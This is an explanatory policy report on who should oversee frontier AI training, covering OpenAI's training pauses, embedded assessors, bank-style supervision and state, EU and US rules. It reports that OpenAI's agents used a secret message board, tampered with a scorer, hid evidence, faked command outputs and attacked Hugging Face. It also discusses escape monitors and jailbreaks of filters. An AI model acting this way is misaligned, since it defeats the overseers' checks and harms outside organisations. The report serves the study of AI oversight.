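No other developer is publicly known to have stopped training on a similar scale. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic believes its safeguards prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. But eWeek reports that Anthropic and Meta had both disclosed cases in which their models accessed real organisations' systems during tests. Meta's model was still in development, and the company blamed a mistake by an outside testing firm, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. A mistake in setting up a test doesn't necessarily mean the model was misaligned, but it shows that these companies' containment could fail too.

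In the closest parallel, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of a recent model for an undisclosed period. A delay at that point is valuable because the company has not yet spent most of the money. Google's limits on Gemini 4 Argon restricted customers rather than training. By early December, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI had announced no comparable halt to training.

Developers may have stopped training runs without telling anyone. OpenAI had the most serious publicly known incident and published a lot about its response. It may therefore look more restrained than a rival that pauses quietly, or more reckless than one that hides its accidents.

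### Does OpenAI deserve credit for stopping?

The case for OpenAI is that it held back its most valuable models in the middle of a close race. The September pause is the better evidence. The agent's contact with a chatbot seems to have done little damage, yet the company halted much more than the run that had gone wrong. This counts against the view that AI companies stop only after serious harm.

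One explanation is that the serious harm had already happened in July. By September, OpenAI was under close scrutiny, and Altman had promised only eight days earlier to admit outside evaluators. Carrying on after another escape would have been embarrassing. When two employees gave their warning before the attack, there was much less public pressure, and executives put the release schedule first. In both pauses, OpenAI chose what to stop, how long to stop and what evidence it would need to restart.

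Both accounts can be right. OpenAI has shown that it will stop training for days or weeks when a specific safeguard fails, and spend money to repair it. Those pauses could end once engineers had fixed the safeguard and tested it. Misalignment is harder to resolve, because if Birch might be hiding its aims and no test can settle the question, the company could wait for months without learning much, under growing pressure to accept weaker evidence.

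In August, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run so that it could first test its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. It didn't set a start date or specify how much evidence would be enough. In October it described resuming frontier training, but it doesn't appear to have said whether that included this run. By early December, outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had started the run, redesigned it or dropped it, or whether it had waited for the evidence it wanted.

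## Do insiders know what an outside reviewer cannot?

The best argument for letting AI companies approve their own training runs starts with the fact that their staff know more than an outside reviewer would. OpenAI's researchers, for example, know whether the company has started training its next model, how the model has behaved and which alarms turned out to be false. An outsider with the power to approve the run would have to learn all of this from them.

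### Why insiders might judge better

Suppose Birch's score on a safety test falls suddenly halfway through training. An engineer who has worked on a dozen runs suspects a faulty grader, because Alder's scores once fell the same way, and she confirms it within the hour. She is relying on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing a job and can't fully put into words. A reviewer without that knowledge might stop a safe run over a broken grader, or accept an explanation that anyone on the team would have doubted.

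The company also holds the unreleased model and its logs, so it can test a suspicion the same day. It has good reasons to keep its weights and methods secret, since a thief could use the weights and a rival could use the methods to move faster. Few people can judge a frontier model, and many of them already work for the developers. An outside approver could therefore be slower, less informed and less skilled than the people it overruled, and might make worse decisions than they would, despite their bias.

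### What a company can share

Outside reviewers need a developer's permission, not special skill, to get access to its unreleased models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the evaluators access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw reasoning. A developer can't fairly dismiss outside reviewers as unfit to judge for lacking access that it could give them.

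Secrecy is a better reason for caution, but it mostly affects how a company shares information. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini by AVERI, an organisation that works on AI audits. Hardware checks helped keep AVERI's questions hidden from Google and Gemini's weights hidden from AVERI, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. The method still required some trust in Google. AVERI published no safety score, so the public learned more about the method than about Gemini.

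In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) suggest sorting information by audience. A developer could tell the public which kinds of task its internal models perform and how they score on well-known tests, while telling only regulators and trusted reviewers where the models work in the training process and how much freedom they have. Charnock and colleagues concede that reviewers might still find the company's practices alarming, but reviews are partly meant to uncover such practices.

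Tacit knowledge is harder to share, though a reviewer can learn some of it by talking to staff. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said of employees, "They tell you what you're missing." Her point supports giving reviewers more access to staff. Reviewers could also learn by spending time at the company, as its engineers did when they were new.

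Outsiders sometimes find what insiders have missed. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents, and Charnock and colleagues report that he found several new vulnerabilities. At OpenAI, engineers with full access took two months to understand what their agents' unauthorised internet traffic meant.

Speed matters most in an emergency, when the people watching a training run should be free to stop it at once. Because a mistaken stop usually does little harm, the need for speed is a good reason to let insiders halt training without asking anyone, but a much weaker reason to let them continue without asking.

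For planned decisions, a reviewer's speed depends on whether they already know the company. Suppose learning its systems takes five weeks and judging a model takes one. A visiting reviewer needs six weeks every time, while a reviewer who stays needs six weeks for the first model and one week for each model after that.

The shortage of qualified people is the hardest of these problems to solve. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny. A team that small can't check everything a company does, so it has to choose what to examine and rely on the company for the rest.

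### Producing evidence and judging it

Even where insiders know more, they don't necessarily have the best claim to decide. An engineer who testifies about why a bridge fell may understand bridges better than anyone else in the court, but a judge or jury decides the case.

Suppose Birch's engineers establish that their monitor catches 95% of attempts to leave the sealed environment. They know better than anyone how they got that number. But whether the public should accept the risk from the 5% it misses depends on how bad an escape could be and who would suffer from it, and building monitors gives nobody special authority to decide this.

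The two jobs overlap because whoever picks the tests influences the verdict. An outside approver who sees only the evidence the company chose may repeat the company's conclusion. The approver therefore needs enough expertise to ask for different evidence and run some tests of its own, though it doesn't need to know how to train Birch.

### Six days inside OpenAI

In August 2026, OpenAI let three outsiders investigate how its agents had behaved in the attack on Hugging Face. They were Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. According to Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they spent six days on OpenAI's premises. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice because the first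 data had gaps.

OpenAI provided about 1,300 records of what the agents did, including their raw reasoning, and Greenblatt (2026) summarizes the findings. An agent that had decided its hacking task was impossible set up a secret message board on 8 July. Within hours more than 50 agents were using it, and they soon worked out a general way to generate the answers they were supposed to find by hacking.

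The agents then worried that the automatic scorer would fail them for cheating. They tried to tamper with the scorer, swap the programs they had to attack for easier ones, and hide the evidence in their own records. Some agents ended their runs to learn how the scorer worked and tell the others. In more than 7% of the records, an agent had faked the output of a command, though the fakes the investigators saw were obvious tests. The investigators thought the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

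The attack grew out of this cheating. The agents most often joined to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR counted 700 attackers, up from an earlier belief that there had been one or two. About 1,200 agents used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files.

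These findings changed the public's understanding of the attack from the work of one or two stray agents to that of a large group working together. They also seem to have helped OpenAI, which disclosed in its technical report that the outside assessment had informed its analysis. OpenAI already had the records, so the investigators contributed by reading them with different questions in mind.

The investigators' agreement with OpenAI limited them to studying the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack, and almost all their data came from 7 to 13 July. Agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but the investigation covered neither. The investigators couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI had also made unavailable to its own researchers. They relied on AI models to read the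 records, and one of those models had played a small part in the attack.

The agreement also did not allow the investigators to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach had spread, or whether the planned repairs were good enough. These are the questions an approver would most need to answer. The investigators explained what the agents had done, and OpenAI alone judged when training could resume.

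OpenAI redacted almost nothing that mattered to the investigators' conclusions. Anthropic let METR look at a much broader subject, the speed of its research, but then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A company can limit an outside review by narrowing its scope or by redacting evidence, so readers who check only for redactions would think too well of OpenAI's arrangement.

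### The embedded assessors of autumn 2026

An embedded assessor works inside an AI company, with nearly the same access as an employee. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need this access because much of the danger depends on the company's monitors and procedures, which nobody can examine by testing a finished model.

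In September, Anthropic committed to hosting outside assessors. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that it points to bank supervision as a model. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from their report, but METR could tell readers about any redactions and whether the findings depended significantly on the missing information.

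On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The table compares their work with what METR had already done at Anthropic. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through its training.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main access | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | How much AI is speeding up research, and the danger this poses | A private risk report, internal data on computing power and staff numbers, about 15 interviews | The public, with redactions |
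| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, approved staff | The public, in two reports with possible redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside a model during training | The model's internal workings | Mainly OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
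| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, records of the run and its monitoring | The public, with possible redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect bad behaviour | A handful of models, past test records, safety cases | The public, for released models; the board's safety committee, for everything |

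These tasks are well chosen. METR's covers a training run, and decisions about training are usually the last that outsiders hear about. METR sets its own priorities within that run, according to OpenAI's terms as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to let METR test the company's monitors again. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will look for models that try to subvert the alignment of their successors as well as their own.

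The access falls short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised assessors in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

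Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that Birch's monitors were off for two days in June. If the records are incomplete and OpenAI won't confirm this, Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI refused to confirm something, but not what the engineer said. This rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also gives the company a say in whether the most revealing kind of evidence is published.

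Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding makes it look bad. Transluce is more restricted. It may publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which could be the models that help train their successors. However, the board's Safety and Security Committee will get Transluce's full findings. This may be the most useful clause in the agreement, because the committee has had little evidence from outside OpenAI's management, and Paul Christiano is now there to read the results.

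Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's rules for assessors also say the company wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a security hole that hackers could use, but if the finding is that a training run isn't safe, the run could end before anyone outside hears about it.

None of the assessors has a publicly documented power to stop anything. Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's committee, or directly to the committee. In October, Rosenbacke and colleagues found no developer that had described who outside the company could stop its work.

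### Can the assessors afford to disagree?

METR and Transluce take no payment from the companies for these assessments, which removes the simplest conflict of interest, but they accept free computing. METR discloses that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access and tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. It also uses these for its own research.

Evaluators can't do this work without access, so access is worth more to them than most fees would be. A company that dislikes a report can offer less access the following year or invite someone else. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team in advance, screening them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable for people who will see unreleased models, but it lets OpenAI veto its own assessors.

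Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, is in the most awkward position. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its assessment, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it is hard to assess a possible future buyer impartially.

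Apollo has tested OpenAI's methods for preventing scheming. If those methods turn out to work badly, Apollo may have to revise conclusions it reached with OpenAI's researchers. Moore and colleagues' auditor faced similar pressure after approving a borderline practice.

People also move between the companies and the organisations that assess them. METR began inside the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. An evaluator who hopes to work for Anthropic next year might soften a report without noticing. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Similarly, under the US Federal Deposit Insurance Act, a senior bank examiner who leaves the regulator must wait a year before taking a paid job with a bank they oversaw. But in AI, a long wait shrinks the already small pool of qualified people.

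Many AI safety researchers also share donors, friends and an outlook. The effective altruism movement, whose links to OpenAI's 2023 board worried Fan and Nguyen, has supported a lot of AI safety research. A shared outlook could make evaluators too trusting of people they know or too ready to expect disaster. It also means that two evaluators who agree may not have formed their opinions independently.

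Outside evaluators have so far shown more independence than these conflicts would suggest. In May and again in November, METR publicly challenged Anthropic's account of its automated research. Greenblatt's summary lists what his team wasn't allowed to examine, and Transluce published the restrictions on its work before it began. Evaluators anxious to please a company would probably have been vaguer. But none of these assessments forced a developer to stop a valuable training run, so the evaluators' independence hasn't yet been tested when a company has the most to lose.

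### What government institutes can do

A government institute doesn't need a developer's goodwill to pay its staff. Examples include Britain's AI Security Institute, the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the European Union's AI Office.

The British and American institutes have shown that they can find real weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI gave both of them non-public versions of the filters that block harmful requests. Charnock and colleagues report that government testers got past the filters in several ways, including "universal jailbreaks", which defeat a safeguard across many kinds of request. The companies used the results to strengthen their filters. This work was useful for preventing customers from misusing a model, but it doesn't show whether the model is safe to use in training its successor.

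*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants in a simulated AI company. It also examined whether the models could tell a test from real use. An examiner inside a real company could compare such results with records of what the model did during real research.

Governments have less expertise than these examples might suggest. METR is a partner of the British institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office, so officials who wanted a second opinion on METR's work might struggle to find one. Governments would also have to compete for staff with companies that pay partly in shares. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, from April 2026, criticised government testing and reported that CAISI was about to get a new director.

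Public institutes could probably judge whether a developer's evidence supports its claims, at least with help from outside specialists. They are less ready to produce all that evidence themselves, and may not need to.

### Resident examiners

A bank's staff also understand its loans much better than any official does, but they don't get the last word on whether the bank is safe. In Rosenbacke and colleagues' account, a supervisor sits inside the bank, and the state or a levy on banks pays for the work. The supervisor can start with a question, move on to a warning and then an order, and finally freeze a product or take away the bank's licence. Supervisors use the milder powers far more often, and banks take those seriously because they know the harsher ones could follow.

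| Test | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI | Resident bank supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | Anthropic invited it | OpenAI | The state |
| Who pays it? | Not Anthropic, though it supplies free computing | METR and Transluce take no payment for their assessments, but OpenAI supplies computing | The state, or a levy on all banks |
| What does it see? | Broad internal evidence | Selected models, records and staff | The bank's business, from inside |
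| Can it stop the work? | No | No | Yes |
| Who can remove it? | Anthropic, by ending its access | OpenAI, by ending or not renewing its access | The state, but not the bank |

Rosenbacke and colleagues criticise Anthropic for adopting the practice of placing examiners inside a company without the independent funding, the series of escalating steps or the power to act. The criticism about funding is a little harsh, since METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but the other two are fair. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers pay into a common fund, run by an independent body, to pay for a team inside each company. That team could halt a short list of actions, such as starting a very large training run or letting agents operate outside a sealed environment.

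They would define a very large run by how much computing power it uses, which could miss capable models as developers learn to train them with less. The list would close much of that gap if it also included the first time a developer uses a new model to help build its successor.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests a practical way to divide the work. The developer makes specific claims about safety, and the evaluator tries to verify or disprove them. To test a claim that Birch's monitor catches 95% of escape attempts, for example, an examiner could secretly stage 40 attempts. If the monitor caught only 34, the examiner could reject the claim, because a monitor that catches 95% would do that badly less than 2% of the time. The examiner would not need to know how to build a monitor. Passing the test would prove less, since Birch might try tricks the examiner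 had not thought of.

The examiner would also have to be there all the time. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with public reports at least every quarter, of how companies monitor their internal agents, what those agents can access and how well aligned the models are. Quarterly reports are frequent enough to inform the public, but if new models arrived every six weeks, two would appear between reports, so the examiner would need to give the company a separate decision on each.

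Supervising banks is easier in some ways than reviewing AI models. Bank supervisors have long experience of how banks fail and can measure a bank's capital, while nobody can yet measure how misaligned a model is. Supervisors can also grow too close to the people they work beside, especially if they are based at the company rather than visiting. Rotating examiners between companies would help, but they would need weeks to learn how each new company works and could carry secrets to a rival.

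One can also fairly ask why an unelected nonprofit should be able to stop a company's work. A government has a better claim to that power, but developers could start with a nonprofit without waiting for a government to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks agreed to let their clearing house examine them and suspend or expel those that failed, with laws coming later.

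A developer not ready to give outsiders a full veto could sign a contract letting its embedded assessors pause a training run for ten days. Training would then resume unless the board extended the pause, so a mistaken assessor couldn't block the company for long. OpenAI's own pause in September lasted eleven days. The contract would also have to guarantee the assessors' access for a fixed term, or they might worry about losing it after their first pause.

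## What must governments be told, and who can intervene?

An assessor with a contractual right to a ten-day pause could restrain only a developer that had agreed to the contract, but a government can apply one rule to every developer, including reluctant ones. Officials can't question a training run they don't know about, so their influence depends first on what companies must tell them.

A government can get involved in five ways, listed here from weakest to strongest:

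1. **Publication.** The company publishes its safety rules or test results, and officials read them along with everyone else.
2. **Notification after the fact.** The company privately tells an agency about an accident, or about a risk it has already taken.
3. **Notice beforehand.** The company tells an agency before it starts a training run or a risky internal use, but doesn't have to wait for an answer.
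4. **Review with advice.** The agency or an independent reviewer examines the plan and gives an opinion, which the company may ignore.
5. **Review with power to stop.** If the reviewer objects, the company has to wait.

American law deals almost entirely with the first two steps. European law goes further, but lawyers disagree about how much of it applies to a model that stays inside the company.

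### What California and New York require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which also protects some whistleblowers, took effect in January 2026. It places its main duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, or have begun training one with the intent to use that many. Together with their affiliates, they must also have had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Anthropic's 2024 revenue was below that threshold, but its 2025 revenue was about nine times the threshold.

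These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. When they release a model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments.

California's law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so Birch's makers could use it to build Cedar without publishing a report on it. In 2025, before the law passed, Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could be read as covering more than public release, a reading that California's definition rules out.

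Every three months, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a separate, private summary of any assessment it has made of the catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. The company can choose another "reasonable schedule" by informing the office in writing. The law doesn't specify what the assessment must cover or require the office to respond.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is similar but somewhat stricter. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March, and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules under it. The New York State Senate's bill text (2026) uses California's computing and revenue thresholds. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists higher fines for repeated violations.

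| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after having reason to believe it happened |
| Deadline if someone may die or suffer serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the company chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts |
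| Who reads them | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Even New York's higher fine is less than Anthropic's average revenue per half hour in the third quarter. Neither law's reporting rules let the state halt a training run.

California's lawmakers considered a stronger version of SB 53 that would have required annual outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether companies followed their own safety rules, according to the California State Assembly. Lawmakers also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and made the assessments of internal use, which were originally meant to be public, confidential, according to another analysis from the California Legislature.

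*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), makes the more basic criticism that SB 53 sets no minimum standard, so a company could publish a framework that promises almost nothing, or drop a promise by publishing a new version. ARI preferred the RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it, which barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The final version replaced that ban with transparency and reporting rules close to California's.

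The criticism is right about standards, but SB 53 gives published promises some legal force. A company can be fined for breaking its own framework or for making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Because the company can defend a statement as honest and reasonable, the law works better against lies than against motivated reasoning.

### Was the attack on Hugging Face reportable?

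SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two involve death or bodily injury, after someone gains access to a model's weights or a company loses control of a model. The third is catastrophic harm, with more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage. The fourth, which requires no victims, occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

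The July attack killed nobody, so it would have to fit the fourth kind. It seems close to fitting, because OpenAI's agents tampered with the scorer and hid evidence in their own records. But the law excludes behaviour during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was running a hacking test, so its lawyers could argue that the exclusion applies. The state could reply that nobody had designed the test to make agents attack another company. OpenAI could also cite the outside investigators' view that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

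The public can't easily find out whether OpenAI filed a report, because California exempts these reports from its public records law. From 2027 the state will publish a yearly summary without company names.

The two states' deadlines also start at different times. California's 15 days begin when a company discovers the incident, probably July in OpenAI's case. New York's 72 hours can begin when a company learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred, and a regulator might argue that OpenAI knew enough in May, when its engineers first noticed the agents' internet traffic. New York's rule gives companies a reason to investigate odd signals quickly, but it may also lead them to report many harmless ones to the office.

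### A threshold that misses many frontier models

The figure of 10²⁶ operations dates from a time when the best models generally needed the most computing power. According to Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer operations than that, including some that advanced the frontier.

SB 53 covers Anthropic if it has trained even one model above the threshold, and the word "most" suggests that it has. But nearly all the law's duties concern "frontier models", meaning those above the threshold. A company doesn't have to publish a release report for a smaller model or include the model in its private summaries of internal use. The law encourages companies to report critical incidents involving smaller models but doesn't require them to. Its whistleblower protections also cover dangers from a frontier developer's smaller models.

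How the law counts operations matters even more when AI helps to build AI. California and New York count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Suppose Birch takes 6 × 10²⁵ operations to pretrain and 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. The total is 9 × 10²⁵, just below the threshold. If Alder's agents used another 4 × 10²⁵ operations to write practice problems and run small experiments for Birch, the total would be 1.3 × 10²⁶, but neither law clearly counts the agents' work. A developer could therefore move effort from training into AI-driven research and stay below the threshold without trying to avoid the law.

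As training becomes more efficient each year, more models with dangerous abilities can fall below SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If efficiency improved fourfold annually, a model with the same abilities as one that needed 2 × 10²⁶ operations when the law passed would need only 5 × 10²⁵ a year later, and would not be covered.

Lawmakers could lower the figure, but they would have to keep lowering it, and each cut would bring in more companies with harmless models. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but only the legislature can change the law. The department has to consider whether outsiders could check that a new definition applies, which they can't easily do when the definition depends on computing power.

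For successor training, a better trigger would be what the model does. Charnock and colleagues define an internally deployed model by its access to "privileged tasks", such as AI research, producing training data, evaluating other models and maintaining the systems that run them. It doesn't matter whether the company also sells the model. Under that definition, Birch would count as soon as it began running experiments for Cedar, however little computing power it had used. To limit paperwork, lawmakers could apply the rule only to companies that spend a lot on AI research.

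The revenue test has a different weakness, because a lab with rich investors but no products could train a very capable model without having to give California a safety framework or a summary of the model's internal use. It would still have to report critical incidents.

### Europe's earlier warning

The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than this poses a systemic risk, meaning one with large effects across the EU. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. Engineers reserve computing power in advance, so a company will often know before training begins. The European rule is therefore the closest thing in force to a requirement to notify a government before training, though the company doesn't have to wait for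 permission.

At 9 × 10²⁵ operations, Birch would not trigger the main duties in California and New York, but it would be at nine times the European threshold. It is unclear from Kaplan's statement how many Claude models would also meet the European threshold.

A Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, adds more detail. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) points out that the code's list of sources of systemic risk includes a model's ability to automate AI research. Charnock and colleagues note that a company's report on a model must describe how it has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But the company doesn't have to submit this report until it is about to put the model on the European market, and by then Birch may have finished its work on Cedar.

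Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate models on the market, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the limit would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

### Does the EU law cover internal use?

Pistillo, who also worked on *AI Behind Closed Doors*, calls this "an open question". The Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service, which it defines to include a company's own use of the system within the EU. Pistillo also examines whether the Act could apply when a system runs outside the EU but people in the EU use its output. That would matter for American developers, which may do all their training in the United States.

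The rules for general-purpose models are harder to apply, because they depend on whether a company has placed the model on the market. The Act's preamble says they shouldn't apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to providing a product and don't affect people's rights. If Birch does most of the work on Cedar and the company sells Cedar in Europe, it is hard to argue that Birch's work isn't essential to providing Cedar.

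The case against coverage relies on two exemptions, one for models and systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development, and another for research, testing and development before a product goes on the market or into service.

The first exemption fits an experimental model that never leaves the laboratory. It fits Birch badly because Birch also writes ordinary company software and will later be sold, so research isn't its sole purpose. The second is a better defence, because Cedar isn't on the market yet and the company can argue that everything Birch does for Cedar is part of Cedar's development. An official could answer that the company put Birch itself into service when staff began relying on it. Both readings are plausible, so a company planning a training run can't be sure which a court would choose.

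The Commission may soon have to take a position. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026), it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October how they contain and test their models, and some lawyers thought the research exemption put such testing outside the law. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

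### From a revoked order to a moral commitment

In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report to the US government any ongoing or planned training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, how they protected the model weights, and the results of their safety tests. The order did not require companies to get permission to train. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Congress hasn't agreed on a replacement. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a bill that would block state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In September, Senate negotiators went much further with a draft that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe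 models, and override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

The Senate draft would have been on the fifth step, but *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that the negotiations had stalled. Two days later, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported that a separate attempt by Senator Mark Warner had failed.

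Overriding state laws could leave the public with less information. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so a weak national law could end the requirement for private summaries of internal use without replacing it. A strong national law would be better than two slightly different state systems.

On the day Everett and Gold's story appeared, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the company signatories as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

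Under the accord, each company promised to set up strong internal controls, have an independent outside auditor check them, and form a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the controls should monitor models' abilities and alignment and stop them from hacking other systems, but he found no mechanism for enforcing any of the commitments. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, quote his prediction that the companies would be "policing each other".

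The accord calls for review but gives the government no role in it. The auditors report to the board of the company they audit, and the phrase "partner with" suggests that the company will choose them, as the plants in Gujarat chose theirs. At xAI and Meta, the board committee would also answer to a founder with extra votes. Still, a regular audit would be an improvement for companies whose boards hear mainly from executives. The accord, which Zuckerberg called a start, also leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law.

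### Investigations and lawsuits since the summer

Officials have used laws that have little to do with AI training. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

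An agency can learn more from a subpoena than from any of the reports SB 53 requires, because it decides what to ask for. But it usually issues one after something has gone wrong, to find out whether the company misled or harmed consumers. An honest company could take an unacceptable risk in training its next model and have little to fear from that inquiry.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, claiming that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate protections (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). A private class action over the same attack had already reached the San Francisco Superior Court. According to Duball, the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of breaking a California law against computer intrusion and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence.

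If the plaintiffs win, AI companies will have to assume they are liable for crimes their agents commit during training. That would encourage them to isolate models properly, at least to prevent accidents whose damages they could afford to pay. But the courts will probably take much longer to decide these cases than developers take to train another model.

### Telling officials before internal use begins

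In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and colleagues propose that before companies deploy a model internally, they write a system card describing its abilities, tests and safeguards, and share it with cleared employees and relevant government agencies. They also want an internal board to decide who may use the model and for what, a technical team to monitor that use, and emergency plans drawn up with governments. They looked for precedents in rules on dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides, where harm can spread quickly and be hard to reverse.

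One proposal is for governments to offer companies something in return, such as help with security or access to energy. A company that needs a new power station might find that attractive, but officials would then have a reason to be lenient with a project they had helped to build.

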